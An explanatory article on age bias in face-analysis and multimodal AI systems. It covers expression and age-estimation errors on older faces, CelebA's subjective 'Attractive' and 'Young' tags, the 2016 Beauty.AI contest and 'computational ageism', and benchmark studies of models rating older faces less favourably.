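# Age bias in face-analysis systems

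## What do face-analysis systems do, and what counts as bias against older people?

Face-analysis systems are programs that take a picture of a face and report where the face is, whose it is, its expression, the person's age, or even how attractive the person is. People encounter them when they unlock a phone, cross a border or apply for an identity card. Many of these programs make more errors on older faces, and some give older faces lower scores. Researchers discuss both problems as age bias, although they are quite different.

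One example of age bias is expression software reporting that a 75-year-old woman is sad or angry when her face is at rest. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five publicly released models on studio portraits. The two trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs, made this mistake with 62% of resting older faces. Developers are bringing such software into care homes, clinical monitoring and companion robots, where, as Wang points out, a carer or doctor may act on a report of distress that does not exist. Someone else usually operates the system, so the older person is badly placed to notice the misreading or object to it.

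### The tasks

Face recognition concerns who is in an image, while face analysis concerns anything else about the face, according to *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation on the face-software tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, calls analysis "characterisation" and says that popular reporting often confuses it with recognition. In looser everyday use, "face analysis" covers both, and either can disadvantage older people.

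Nearly every system begins with face detection, which locates a face in the picture. The detector may also rotate, centre and resize the face, and it outputs a small square image, often 112 pixels on a side. If it misses a face, the later stages cannot analyse it.

Face recognition means deciding whether two images show the same person, or searching for a person in a set of images. In the usual method, described in the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a neural network (a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable weights) turns each face into a list of numbers called a template. A second, simpler program then compares two templates and produces a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. The system compares that score with a threshold that the user has chosen (MITRE, 2021). It can make a false match, which treats two people as one, or a false non-match, which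 rejects two images of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but false non-matches more common, so choosing a threshold requires deciding which error is worse.

Expression recognition assigns a face to a category, usually one of seven: happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust or neutral. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) lists assistive robotics, healthcare and driver monitoring among the uses of expression recognition. Facial age estimation predicts a person's age in years. A related function only checks whether someone is above a limit such as 25. In 2025, NIST changed its test of that function so that the software returns a score instead of true or false.

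Other systems judge looks or character. Much of the research on looks uses CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no tags such as "Eyeglasses", "Young" and "Attractive". Users can now also ask multimodal models (general AI models that take images and text and answer in text) any of these questions in ordinary words, without training them specially for the task. Researchers have asked such models to guess ages, and *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) reports that these models systematically overrate facial attractiveness.

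### From labelled photographs to a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories. It learns from training images, each of which has a label giving the answer it should produce. For each image in a batch, the classifier produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label. The training program then adjusts the classifier's weights slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch.

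*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes in full one such training run, for an age estimator designed for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. The run used 1.45 million enrolment photographs and 80,000 rounds of adjustment, with 512 photographs in each. Early in training, the loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the label, so for a face labelled 70, an estimate of 64 gives a loss of 18 and an estimate of 68 gives a loss of 2. Later the formula shifts towards one that levels off at 1, where the loss for a 20-year error (1.00) is only slightly larger than for a 6-year error (0.86). The change is meant to stop a few wrong birth dates in the records from distorting the whole model.

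This procedure rewards agreement with the labels, whatever they are. Athar and colleagues acknowledge the consequence for their own system, which is supposed to audit the birth dates people declare but uses those same dates as its labels.

A trained model produces numbers, which the program then has to turn into a decision. For expressions, it normally picks the category with the highest score. For a yes-or-no question, it needs a cut-off. The Aadhaar system uses 60, the age at which people in India can claim certain pensions and benefits. A government audit found 57,394 people under 60 drawing old-age pensions. Athar and colleagues compared an exact cut-off with two versions that add a margin on either side. With a margin of 6 years, the software counts a person as 60 or over only if their estimated age is at least 66, and as under 60 only if it is below 54. Anyone in between has their documents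 checked.

| Margin around 60 | People aged 60 or over judged to be younger | People under 60 judged to be 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| 2.7 years | 11.0% | 1% at most |
| 6 years | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same model, with equally accurate estimates. The errors fall because the software gives no decision for people whose age it estimates to be near 60. Part of the 21.4% arises because the photographs stop at age 75. Everyone over 60 in them is within 15 years of the threshold, so a modest underestimate can put them below it. Under the proposed design, a flag leads only to manual review, but a pension office that applied the exact rule automatically would turn away about one in five genuine claimants.

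### Error gaps, age preferences and absence

An error gap is a difference in a system's error rate or accuracy between older and younger people on the same task, as in the care-home example. Measuring a gap requires a correct answer for every image. Wang had these answers because the portraits came from FACES, a database in which 171 adults aged 19 to 80 each posed six expressions. Each photograph's file name records the expression posed. If the file name gives "neutral" and the model outputs "angry", anyone with access to the database can confirm that the model is wrong.

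An age preference is a tendency to give younger faces better scores on a judgement that has no correct answer. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two annotators separately tag the same 1,000 CelebA photographs. The annotators disagreed about "Eyeglasses" 3 times, "Young" 169 times and "Attractive" 377 times. Two people tossing coins would disagree about 500 times. In the three eyeglasses cases, the glasses were on top of the person's head. A tighter definition would settle those cases, but no definition would settle the 377 disagreements about "Attractive". *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) sorts the CelebA tags by how much they depend on the observer, and classes "Attractive" as subjective and "Young" as between subjective and objective.

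For this kind of judgement, accuracy means only agreement with whoever supplied the labels. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, warn that a model can reproduce the "Attractive" labels accurately while also reproducing the norms of appearance behind them. A more accurate model would reproduce those norms more closely. Similarly, "overrate" in the multimodal study can only mean "rate higher than people do", since no instrument measures beauty. Researchers can still measure an age preference by comparing the scores of younger and older faces, or by altering the apparent age of one face and checking whether its score changes. Whether the score should change is a question about values that more photographs will not answer.

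The preference matters wherever someone acts on the score. For instance, developers use CelebA to build face-editing software. If such a tool relies on the dataset's attractiveness tag to make a portrait more attractive, it may simply make the sitter look younger. The preference could also matter in cosmetic surgery, since researchers have already compared multimodal models as facial analysts for plastic surgeons.

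The two problems are harder to separate than the definitions suggest, because the distinction depends on where the labels came from. The expression labels in AffectNet record what annotators saw in internet photographs, and nobody knows what the people in them felt. If annotators tend to see sadness in wrinkled faces, a model trained on their labels will learn the same error, and a test with labels of the same kind will count it as correct. FACES avoids this by recording the intended expression, but its faces are posed.

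Absence from a dataset is a different kind of disadvantage, because it concerns a collection of images rather than a judgment about one person. Gaya-Morey and colleagues looked for well-controlled photographs on which to test expression software. They found four suitable datasets of children, five of adults under 60, and only one of people aged 60 and over. That dataset, FACES, has 114 pictures per expression but none for surprise. AffectNet has no age labels, so a model can score well on it overall while doing much worse on older faces, without anyone noticing. A care home choosing expression software would have the same problem, since the supplier's overall accuracy figure may be almost no guide to how well the software works on residents.

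Some datasets lack older faces more completely than others. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that even FairFace and UTKFace, the most inclusive of the five face datasets it examined, lacked some age brackets, such as 70 and over. That seems too strong for UTKFace, which probably has few people over 70 rather than none, since Athar and colleagues list ages up to 116 and report results for people over 70. In CelebA, the shortage is mainly of older women. *Fairness is in the details* (2025) reports that 73% of the women in CelebA are in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men.

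Generated images can have the same fault. Media scholars use the term "visual ageism" for digital media that show older people too rarely or in a prejudiced way, and an image generator that seldom produces an older face would add to it. Developers of face recognition have also become interested in training on artificial faces, which they can make in unlimited quantities, so a shortage of older faces in generated images could carry over into the recognition systems trained on them.

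### Which age, and how old is "older"?

Chronological age is the time since a person's birth. Apparent age is how old the person looks to others, and researchers measure it by averaging a group of people's guesses. The APPA-REAL dataset has both for almost 8,000 faces, with about 38 guesses per image according to *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020). That many guesses make the average very stable, but it can still differ from the person's chronological age. *Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (2016) points out that lighting, setting and the annotators' own perceptions all affect the average.

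Software that estimates age from a photograph can use only the person's appearance. When Athar and colleagues tested one of their models on APPA-REAL, its average error was 4.75 years against real ages and 4.22 against apparent ages, so it estimated how old people look somewhat more accurately than how old they are. Eligibility for a pension at 60 depends on real age, so relying on appearance puts a youthful-looking claimant of 64 at a disadvantage. Apparent age is likely to matter more for judgements of attractiveness or character, because these are based only on the face.

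Studies also define "older" differently. Some start at 50, others at 65, and Wang's older group, drawn from the FACES database, runs from 69 to 80. Gaya-Morey and colleagues label their elderly group "60+", but its photographs also come from FACES, so everyone in it is at least 69. CelebA records only whether an annotator considered the person young, not the person's age. A gap measured on people aged 50 and over, many of them in their fifties, is not comparable with one measured on people in their seventies. The studies include hardly anyone in their eighties or nineties, since FACES stops at 80 and the Aadhaar photographs stop at 75.

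### Ageism

The word "ageism" comes from the American physician and gerontologist Robert Butler. According to AnnaMarie Callanta in the magazine *Generations*, Butler was watching a community near Washington resist housing for older residents in 1968 when he told a reporter, "It's like racism. It's ageism." Shapiro (2021), in *Slight Antedating of "Ageism"*, traces the term in print to an article Butler published the following winter in *The Gerontologist*, which defines it as "prejudice by one age group toward other age groups". Under that definition, young people can be victims too. The World Health Organization's *Ageism* also defines the term broadly, as stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination based on age, directed at others or at oneself.

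Software has no prejudices, so on these definitions any ageism must lie with the people who choose the photographs, write the labels and buy the product, though they need not intend it. The International Longevity Center's *Ageism in America*, which Butler introduced, counts as ageism practices that disadvantage older people without anyone being aware of it. A developer who never tests on a face over 60 fits that description. Stypinska (2022) argues in *AI ageism* that the older definitions are still too narrow for algorithms and automatic decisions, and proposes "AI ageism" as a wider term. "Computational ageism", a phrase from 2017, is narrower and refers to ageism that computation makes possible.

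## What does "computational ageism" mean, and where did the idea come from?

"Computational ageism" refers to the risk that computers will strengthen a preference for youth, because software can measure youth more easily than beauty. The phrase comes from a 2017 paper on automated beauty contests. In 2016, software judged thousands of selfies in a contest called Beauty.AI. Newspapers covered that contest mainly as a case of racial bias, but two of its five judges scored entrants on how young they looked.

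### The two rounds of Beauty.AI

Youth Laboratories, a six-person company that develops anti-ageing technology, announced the winners of the first round in February 2016. Its press release, *Beauty.AI 1.0 Announces the First Humans Judged by a Robot Jury* (2016), reports over 5,000 entrants and three programs as judges. RYNKL scored how wrinkled people were within their age group, MADIS scored how closely they resembled models of the same racial group, and the third program looked for features they shared with famous actors. The release names ten winners and adds that some age groups over 50 "lacked qualified submissions".

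It does not explain what made an entry qualified. Perhaps few older people entered a contest that ran on a phone app. The software may also have rejected some of their photographs. According to Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016), the software sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people taken in dim light, though nobody reported the same problem with older faces. Either way, older people were missing before any judge had scored them, so the first round is not evidence that the judges gave them low scores.

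The second round opened at the end of April. The organisers automatically re-entered everyone from the first round and offered $1,500 prizes to winners in the 20–29 and 60+ groups, according to *Second Beauty Contest, Where Humans Are Judged by Robots Beauty.AI 2.0 Launches* (2016). They wanted older people to take part. Anastasia Georgievskaya, a co-founder of the company, told Digital Trends (2016) that the contest was fairer than the usual kind, where "only pretty women between the ages of 20-30 participate".

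In August the company announced 44 winners, of whom 37 were white, six were Asian and one had dark skin, according to Government Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Update*. In The Guardian's *A beauty contest was judged by AI and the robots didn't like* (2016), the contest's chief science officer, Alex Zhavoronkov, blamed training data that included too few people from ethnic minorities. The company postponed its third contest after the criticism, according to Cosmetics Business' *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*.

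Reports disagree on how many people entered the second round. The Guardian and Digital Trends give about 6,000, Government Technology more than 60,000, and TechSpot and Motherboard 600,000 or more. The lowest figure is probably right, since the first round drew only about 5,000 people and the higher figures are ten and a hundred times as large, as if someone had added zeros. The discrepancy affects how the results are interpreted. Motherboard reports that 7% of entrants came from India and 1% from Africa, which it calculates as 40,000 and 9,000 people. With 6,000 entrants, those percentages would mean about 420 and 60. A figure of 12,000 in CEW's *Are you ready to let a robot judge your looks?* comes from a report of a later talk by Georgievskaya and may be the total for both rounds.

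### What the contest could show about age

The Next Web's *The first AI-judged beauty contest taught us one thing* (2016) lists the five judges of the second round. RYNKL and MADIS returned, joined by three new programs. One scored pimples and pigmentation, another scored facial symmetry, and the third, AntiAgeist, scored the difference between a person's chronological age and perceived age. AntiAgeist used neural networks trained to predict age, according to Youth Laboratories' *New robot AntiAgeist to help judge Beauty.AI 2.0* (2016). A 64-year-old woman whose age it estimated at 58 would therefore beat a 64-year-old woman whose age it estimated at 64.

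Business Insider India's *Here are the winners of the first beauty contest judged by AI* (2016) reports that, among the five winning women aged 18 to 29, the best AntiAgeist score went to an 18-year-old whose age the software estimated as 13. Evidently the method counted looking younger as an advantage even when it meant looking like a child.

Both age-related judges therefore rewarded youthful looks, but the contest is weak evidence of how older people fare against younger ones. The organisers ranked people within age groups, so a 65-year-old never competed with a 25-year-old. TechSpot describes five male and five female winners from each of five age groups. That would make 50 winners, but the company named only 44. The empty places may have been in the oldest groups, as in the first round, but that is a guess. The number of older winners also depended on the rules and on who entered. A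 researcher would need everyone's raw scores, before any adjustment for age, to find out whether the judges scored younger faces higher overall.

Grouping by age also gives less protection than it seems to. A 60+ group would include both a 62-year-old and an 85-year-old, and the 62-year-old would usually have fewer wrinkles. Unless RYNKL adjusted for exact age, it would favour the youngest people in the group.

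The contest does show a deliberate age preference, because the programs' designers chose wrinkles and perceived age as measures of beauty. They also had commercial reasons to do so. Business Insider India reports that the company had licensed RYNKL to some plastic surgery providers. CEW describes the consumer version as an app that scores a user's wrinkles, compares them with those of other people the same age, and recommends skin-care products from partner brands.

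### The experiments on celebrity photographs

The 2017 paper examined how well two neural networks could learn to judge attractiveness from the celebrity photographs in CelebA. The first was a simple network with two stages that filter the image for visual patterns and shrink it, followed by a layer of 512 units that combines the results into a yes or no. The second was Inception-3, a much larger network that Google had already trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. The researchers kept what Inception-3 had learned and trained only a new final stage on the celebrity faces.

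The results need a separate baseline for each tag. About 77% of CelebA's photographs are tagged "Young" and about 51% are tagged "Attractive", so a program that applied each tag to every photograph would be right that often.

| Method | Accuracy on "Attractive" | Accuracy on "Young" |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common answer | about 51% | about 77% |
| Simple network | about 51% | about 78% |
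| Pre-trained network | about 76% | about 83% |

If the test photographs had the same mix of tags as the whole collection, the simple network had learned almost nothing about either youth or attractiveness. The 78% is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' claim that even a rudimentary network can detect youth. The pre-trained network did better than the baseline, cutting the errors on "Attractive" by about half (from 49% to 24%) but the errors on "Young" by only about a quarter (from 23% to 17%). On this measure, it learned more about attractiveness than about youth, although the paper's argument depends on youth being the easier of the two to predict.

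There are better reasons to think youth is easier to measure than looks. Developers can check an age estimate against a birth date, and people agree more about youth, as Wu and colleagues' two annotators did.

*Fairness GAN* (2018) repeats the 2017 paper's account that all these tags came from 50 paid men and women, aged 20 to 30, whom the dataset's creators recruited in mainland China for three months. It suggests that they must have rushed, at about 70 images an hour each, but this seems to be a miscalculation. If 50 people share 202,599 images over 90 eight-hour days, each handles fewer than six images an hour, or about four tags a minute. The pace would approach 70 images an hour only if about 12 people had tagged each photograph.

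The annotators' ages are a better reason for concern. The paper cites a review of facial attractiveness research that found older people tend to prefer older faces. Annotators in their twenties may therefore have tagged fewer older celebrities as "Attractive" than a mixed-age group would have. The dataset has no tags from older annotators to compare, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### How youth could become a proxy for beauty

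The argument for computational ageism starts with the observation that youth is among the most important components of perceived beauty across cultures. The paper takes no position on whether the reasons are biological or social. It adds that software can assess age much more precisely than attractiveness, partly because social media supplies many photographs with ages attached. Developers focus more on features that software can measure accurately than on vague ones, so a developer who wants to measure beauty is likely to end up measuring youth as a proxy. As such tools spread, people see more judgements based on youth, and their own idea of beauty may shift towards it. The paper compares this with cosmetic surgery, which can alter beauty standards because it offers a practical way of meeting them.

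An invented example shows why a proxy can look successful. Suppose annotators judge 100 young faces and 100 older faces, and call 60 of the young faces and 20 of the older ones attractive. A program that labels every young face attractive and every older face unattractive would match the annotators on 60 young faces and 80 older ones, or 70% of the total. A program that called nobody attractive would match them 60% of the time, so the first program appears to detect attractiveness even though it uses only age.

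The program has learned only to identify young faces. It accepts the 40 young faces that the annotators considered unattractive and rejects all 20 of the older faces they considered attractive. The annotators favoured young faces by three to one, and the program exaggerates this preference by never choosing an older face. The overall accuracy of 70% does not show this bias.

A real classifier might behave differently, depending on what else it can detect. If another feature predicted the annotators' choices with 80% accuracy, training would favour that feature, and the classifier would use youth only where it improved the result further. The example shows that a crude proxy can score fairly well, but not that trained networks rely on it.

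The paper's argument covers what developers choose to build as well as what happens inside a network, and Beauty.AI fits the part about developers well. According to Youth Laboratories, Insilico Medicine (Zhavoronkov's other company) developed AntiAgeist after seeing How-Old.net, a Microsoft website that guessed people's ages from photographs. Software that could estimate age was available, so the organisers chose to judge beauty with it, and no network had to learn that shortcut. The final step, in which such tools change what society finds beautiful, remains speculation. The paper describes it as a potential effect and does not measure it.

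### Do attractiveness classifiers rely on youth?

The 2017 researchers did not test whether their own classifier relied on youth, but they mapped how often each pair of CelebA tags occurs together and found that "Attractive" was not strongly associated with any single tag. They concluded that the annotators had judged attractiveness through a complex and somewhat inconsistent process. This finding counts against the simplest version of the researchers' argument, because "Young" would have been strongly associated with "Attractive" if youth were a near-perfect substitute for the annotators' idea of beauty.

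Later studies of the same tags found a clearer connection. *Beyond Identity* (2020) used correlations between CelebA's tags to show that a face tagged "Attractive" usually belongs to a young woman, most likely wearing makeup and accessories. *Fair Multi-Exit Framework for Facial Attribute Classification* (2023) used "Attractive" as one of three tags chosen for their strong correlation with both "Male" and "Young". These findings are compatible with the earlier map, since a tag can have moderate links to several others without a very strong link to any.

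Gender is another possible proxy for attractiveness, besides youth. In CelebA's training photographs, 67.91% of the women carry the "Attractive" tag but only 27.93% of the men, according to *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022). A rule that called every woman attractive and no man attractive would be right for about 68% of the women and 72% of the men. That is as accurate as the youth rule in the invented example, and not far below the 76% that the pre-trained network reached. The women in CelebA are also much younger than the men, so some of the apparent link between youth and attractiveness could arise because the annotators gave the tag to more women.

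Comparing women with women and men with men avoids that problem. Park and He sorted CelebA's other tags into seven bundles that tend to occur together. "Young" fell into a bundle with makeup, lipstick and smiling, while the signs of ageing fell into another with facial hair, body size, neckties and "Male". They assigned each photograph to the bundle it matched best and compared how often annotators had tagged the people in each bundle as attractive. Relative to the youthful bundle, the ageing bundle lowered the odds of an "Attractive" tag substantially more for women than for men. This agrees with the double standard media scholars describe, in which age harms a woman's perceived beauty more than a man's. But a woman with several traits from the ageing bundle departs from feminine conventions as well as youthful ones, so the comparison cannot show how much of the penalty is due to age.

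Correlations between tags also reflect the annotators' choices, and a network trained on those choices might follow them differently. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) comes closer to testing the networks themselves. It uses a separate classifier for each CelebA tag. The method alters a photograph until one classifier's score changes, then runs the other classifiers on the altered photograph to see whether their scores change too. The results are scaled so that the change in the first classifier's score equals 1.

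Altering a face to change its "Young" score moved its "Attractive" score in the same direction by 0.56, more than any other score in the published comparison. The score for heavy makeup hardly moved (−0.05), so the effect was probably not due to makeup that came with a younger face. The reverse effect was weaker. Altering a face to change its "Attractive" score moved "Young" by only 0.24, compared with 1.04 for heavy makeup and 0.67 for an oval face.

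This test is the best evidence here that attractiveness classifiers trained on CelebA respond to youth. It also suggests that youth is one of several features they use, and that makeup is at least as important. This is a weaker claim than the 2017 argument that youth takes the place of beauty altogether. The test provides little evidence about people in their seventies or eighties, because CelebA's "Young" label only separates celebrities who look young from those who don't, and many of the latter may be middle-aged.

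### AI ageism and digital ageism

Computational ageism describes one way software could disadvantage older people. Two later terms are much broader. One is AI ageism, which Stypinska defines as practices and ideologies in the field of AI that "exclude, discriminate, or neglect" older people's interests, experiences and needs. She divides it into five levels.

| Level | What it covers | An example |
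|---|---|---|
| Technical | Age bias in algorithms and datasets | A face dataset that includes nobody over 69 |
| Individual | Prejudices of people who work in AI | An employer who thinks programmers over 30 cannot innovate |
| Discourse | The absence of old age from discussions of AI | Ethics guidelines that mention race and gender but not age |
| Group | Discriminatory effects of automated decisions | Job advertisements that an online platform shows only to younger people |
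| User | Exclusion of older people as users of AI products | A product designed without older users in mind |

Stypinska chose "ageism" over "bias" because she thinks that "bias", a term from computer science, risks reducing inequality to a technical fault. In her view, correcting a dataset would leave most of the problem in place. But her concept covers problems with different causes and remedies, such as a hiring manager's prejudice and a face detector's error, and calling both AI ageism does not show that one leads to the other. Stypinska acknowledges that researchers still have to test how strongly the levels are connected. She has since begun to study them in Germany, Spain, Great Britain and the Netherlands, using policy documents, simulations and interviews with older people.

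"Digital ageism" has a similar range. In *Digital Ageism*, Chu, Nyrup and colleagues (2022) define it as age bias in technology such as AI, with more emphasis on how the disadvantages reinforce one another. In their account, designers who assume that older people are ill or bad with technology leave them out of the design process and build mainly health products for them. Data from those products then over-represent older people with health problems. Developers who rely on the data see more demand for health products, which seems to confirm the original stereotype. The 2017 argument also describes a loop, but one that starts with what software can measure rather than with designers' beliefs.

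Chu and colleagues searched 146 documents on AI ethics and found that only 34 mentioned ageism as a form of bias. Only 12 gave it any context beyond including it in a list. A follow-up paper, *Examining the technology-mediated cycles of injustice that contribute to digital ageism*, looks for evidence of one part of the cycle by counting the older people in seven widely used face datasets. Other scholars use the term "digital ageism" more loosely. The anthology *Digital Ageism*, edited by Rosales, Fernández-Ardèvol and Svensson, applies it to images of old and young people in connection with technology, to marketing, and to the ways people cope with ageism in everyday life.

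The three terms do not always apply to the same cases. A face dataset with nobody over 70 is an example of both AI ageism and digital ageism, but not of computational ageism, because no measure of youth has replaced a measure of beauty. An app that gives people higher beauty scores for looking younger fits all three terms, even if it estimates everyone's age perfectly.

Chu and colleagues also adopt a distinction between harms of allocation, which concern who receives a resource or an opportunity such as a job, and harms of representation, which concern how society sees a group. A low beauty score for an older face from such an app is at first a harm of representation, but it becomes a harm of allocation once someone uses the score to choose between people. *Fairness GAN* has already used CelebA's "Attractive" tag as a stand-in for a decision such as hiring, to test a method for making data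 fairer, while noting that the 2017 paper had raised concerns about the tag.

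## Do current AI models judge older faces less favourably?

In most tests so far, AI models have judged older faces less favourably. Four commercial multimodal models rated older faces as less attractive, and several open models (models that anyone can download and run) also judged older or middle-aged people's characters more harshly. Image generators mostly produce young adults unless the user asks for something else. But few of the tested faces belong to people over 60, so the evidence is weakest for the oldest people.

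Unlike the CelebA classifiers, these models learned from huge numbers of internet images and the text beside them. If people write flattering captions more often for pictures of young people, a model can learn that preference without any images tagged "Attractive".

### Ratings of attractiveness

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to rate 102 photographs of faces from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). An earlier study had collected ratings of the same photographs from 2,513 people. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the paper repeated every question and averaged the answers. Claude and GPT needed 6 rounds to give a stable average, Gemini 9 and Grok 41. The paper then estimated the effect of a face's age while holding its sex and ethnicity constant.

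Human ratings fell by 0.04 points for each year of age. The declines for Claude, Gemini and GPT did not differ significantly from the human one, and Grok's was about 0.01 points a year smaller. The study could barely detect Grok's difference, so it would have missed anything smaller in the other three.

A slope of 0.04 points per year adds up to 0.8 points between the ages of 20 and 40, more than the 0.65 points by which the human raters preferred women's faces to men's. In the models' ratings, the gap between men and women shrank to between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but the effect of age remained. The researchers suggest that the companies' final stage of training, which uses people's reactions to a model's answers, discourages models from favouring one sex or ethnic group but does not address age. They call this speculative and did not test it.

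Grok's weaker slope does not necessarily make it fairer. Its ratings of the same face varied much more between attempts than the other models' ratings did, and the researchers think it may process images less well. A model that detects age less well will show a weaker age preference for that reason alone.

The study provides little evidence about old age because the people in the photographs were 27.7 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 years, so most were in their twenties or early thirties. Extending the human slope to age 75 would give an average rating of about 1.1, which is implausible because nearly everyone would have to give nearly every 75-year-old the lowest possible score. The decline probably slows at some age, but photographs of such young people cannot show when.

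The study also has a conflict of interest, because QOVES, a company that sells personalised beauty advice, ran and funded it and employs all five authors. The main conclusion, that general-purpose AI models overrate people's looks, could help QOVES sell its specialised service, though the result on age is less obviously useful to the company. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and used public photographs and ratings, so others can check the work.

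### Judgements of character and status

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 25 either-or questions, such as whether a person was competent or incompetent, trustworthy or untrustworthy, wealthy or poor. They used an image generator to make studio portraits of 500 invented people: 260 young, 124 middle-aged and 116 elderly. Each model answered every question 12 times for each picture, with the order and lettering of the options varied, and the researchers recorded how often it chose the more favourable description. Because the people are invented, no answer is correct, so a difference between the age groups is an age preference rather than an error gap.

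Their main measure of such differences is "variation strength". For each question, they average the share of favourable answers within each age group and take the standard deviation of the three averages, then average the results over all 25 questions. A score of 0 means every group received the same share of favourable answers, and the theoretical maximum is 0.5. If a model called 70% of young people competent, 61% of middle-aged people and 52% of elderly people, the score for that question would be about 0.07.

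| Model | Variation strength for age | Variation strength for body type |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.107 | 0.119 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.085 | 0.061 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| InternVL3 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.069 |

The paper's introduction swaps the two averages, but the six individual results confirm that 0.075 is the average for age. Ethnicity (0.038) and gender (0.030) mattered much less. Age has the highest average, but body type mattered more in three of the six models, so a different choice of models could easily have given body type the highest average.

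If the three age groups were evenly spaced, an average of 0.075 would correspond to a gap of about 18 percentage points between young and elderly people. Variation strength doesn't show which group is favoured, so a model that favoured elderly people by the same amount would get the same score. Kolli and colleagues report separately that the models systematically associated elderly faces with less favourable traits, for both warmth and competence. The differences between age groups were statistically significant for 78% of the questions on average, ranging from 60% for Qwen3 to 92% for LLaVA and Pixtral.

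The strength of this benchmark is that it changes one feature of a face at a time and keeps the person the same, but it does not do this for age. The young and elderly portraits show different invented people, and the generator may have made its elderly people look frailer or gloomier than real ones. One of the edits, giving people grey hair, hardly changed their scores, which rose by 0.008 for young faces and 0.011 for elderly ones. Grey hair alone therefore cannot explain why the models judged elderly people less favourably. Wrinkles, face shape or a general impression of age may matter more.

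### Do smart clothes help older people more?

Kolli and colleagues also used the image generator to show the same people in different outfits. Smart casual clothes raised the share of favourable answers by 0.173 for elderly people, about twice the increase of 0.082 for young people. The researchers conclude that age amplifies the effect of fashion.

| Outfit | Change for young people | Change for elderly people | Difference |
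|---|---|---|---|
| Smart casual | +0.082 | +0.173 | 0.091 |
| Professional or business | +0.085 | +0.163 | 0.078 |
| Casual | +0.021 | +0.097 | 0.076 |
| Sporty | +0.021 | +0.086 | 0.065 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | +0.017 | 0.084 |

Elderly people gained about 0.08 more than young people from almost any outfit (last column), including streetwear, which lowered young people's scores. Changing from casual to smart casual clothes added 0.061 for young people and 0.076 for elderly people, so smartness itself helped the elderly only a little more. These results give little reason to think that an older person has to dress well to be judged as kindly as a younger one.

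The pictures may explain most of the difference. The original portraits show only the head and shoulders, while the clothing pictures show the whole body, and Kolli and colleagues caution that this affects the comparison. Perhaps a model is less likely to label an older person "dependent" or "insecure" when the picture shows them standing upright. Elderly people also started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve. To separate these effects, researchers would need baseline full-length pictures of the same people in a neutral outfit.

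### Is the preference getting weaker?

Two of the six models are successive versions of Google's Gemma, which allows a rough comparison over time. The variation strength for age fell by about 22%, from 0.085 in Gemma 3 to 0.066 in Gemma 4, and the share of questions with a significant age difference fell from 80% to 72%.

The paper also reports larger reductions, of 42% for questions about status and appearance and up to 58% for questions about personality. Those figures measure how strongly the models reacted to edits such as new clothes or hairstyles, so they do not mean that the age preference halved. The Gemma 3 model has 12 billion weights, while the Gemma 4 model uses about 4 billion at a time. One pair of models is not enough to tell whether the improvement came from better training, the change in size or something else.

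### Why people in their fifties fared worst

Results from photographs of real people are less clear. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) introduced GRAS, a test covering gender, race, age and skin tone. The researchers ask a model whether the person in a photograph has each of 100 traits, half of them positive, such as "honest" and "kind", and half negative, such as "corrupt" and "greedy". They word each question five ways because they found that the wording could change the answer.

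The researchers counted a trait as assigned to an age group if, with at least one of the wordings, the model's average probability of answering "Yes" was higher for that group than for everyone. The table gives the percentage of positive traits assigned to each group, then the percentage of negative traits.

| Model | Twenties | Thirties | Forties | Fifties | Sixties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 58 / 4 | 54 / 22 | 30 / 72 | 10 / 84 | 20 / 22 |
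| LLaVA-1.5 | 78 / 0 | 78 / 4 | 68 / 66 | 10 / 82 | 8 / 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22 / 0 | 28 / 8 | 70 / 58 | 36 / 90 | 40 / 72 |
| Phi-4 | 32 / 2 | 20 / 4 | 12 / 88 | 34 / 96 | 54 / 68 |
| BLIP-2 | 22 / 26 | 64 / 88 | 94 / 100 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 |

Four of the five models assigned more than 80% of the negative traits to people in their fifties, compared with 4% or less to people in their twenties. This is strong evidence that those models treat middle-aged faces differently, but weaker evidence that they generally prefer younger faces, because all four assigned fewer negative traits to people in their sixties than to those in their fifties. PaliGemma 2's share fell from 84% to 22%.

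One possible explanation is the choice of traits. "Corrupt", "greedy", "arrogant" and "ruthless" fit a stereotype of powerful people in late middle age better than one of frail old people. A list with more words such as "forgetful" or "helpless" might have produced a different peak, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

Phi-4 assigned more positive traits to people in their sixties than to any other age group, but also many negative ones, which suggests that it was generally more likely to answer "Yes" about them. BLIP-2 assigned almost every trait, good or bad, to people in their forties and none to people in their sixties. Its answers depended on age but were not consistently unfavourable to older people. Only LLaVA-1.5 assigned the oldest group many negative traits and very few positive ones.

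This way of counting also leaves out the size of a difference. A model slightly more likely to call people in their fifties "rude" would count the same as one far more likely to do so.

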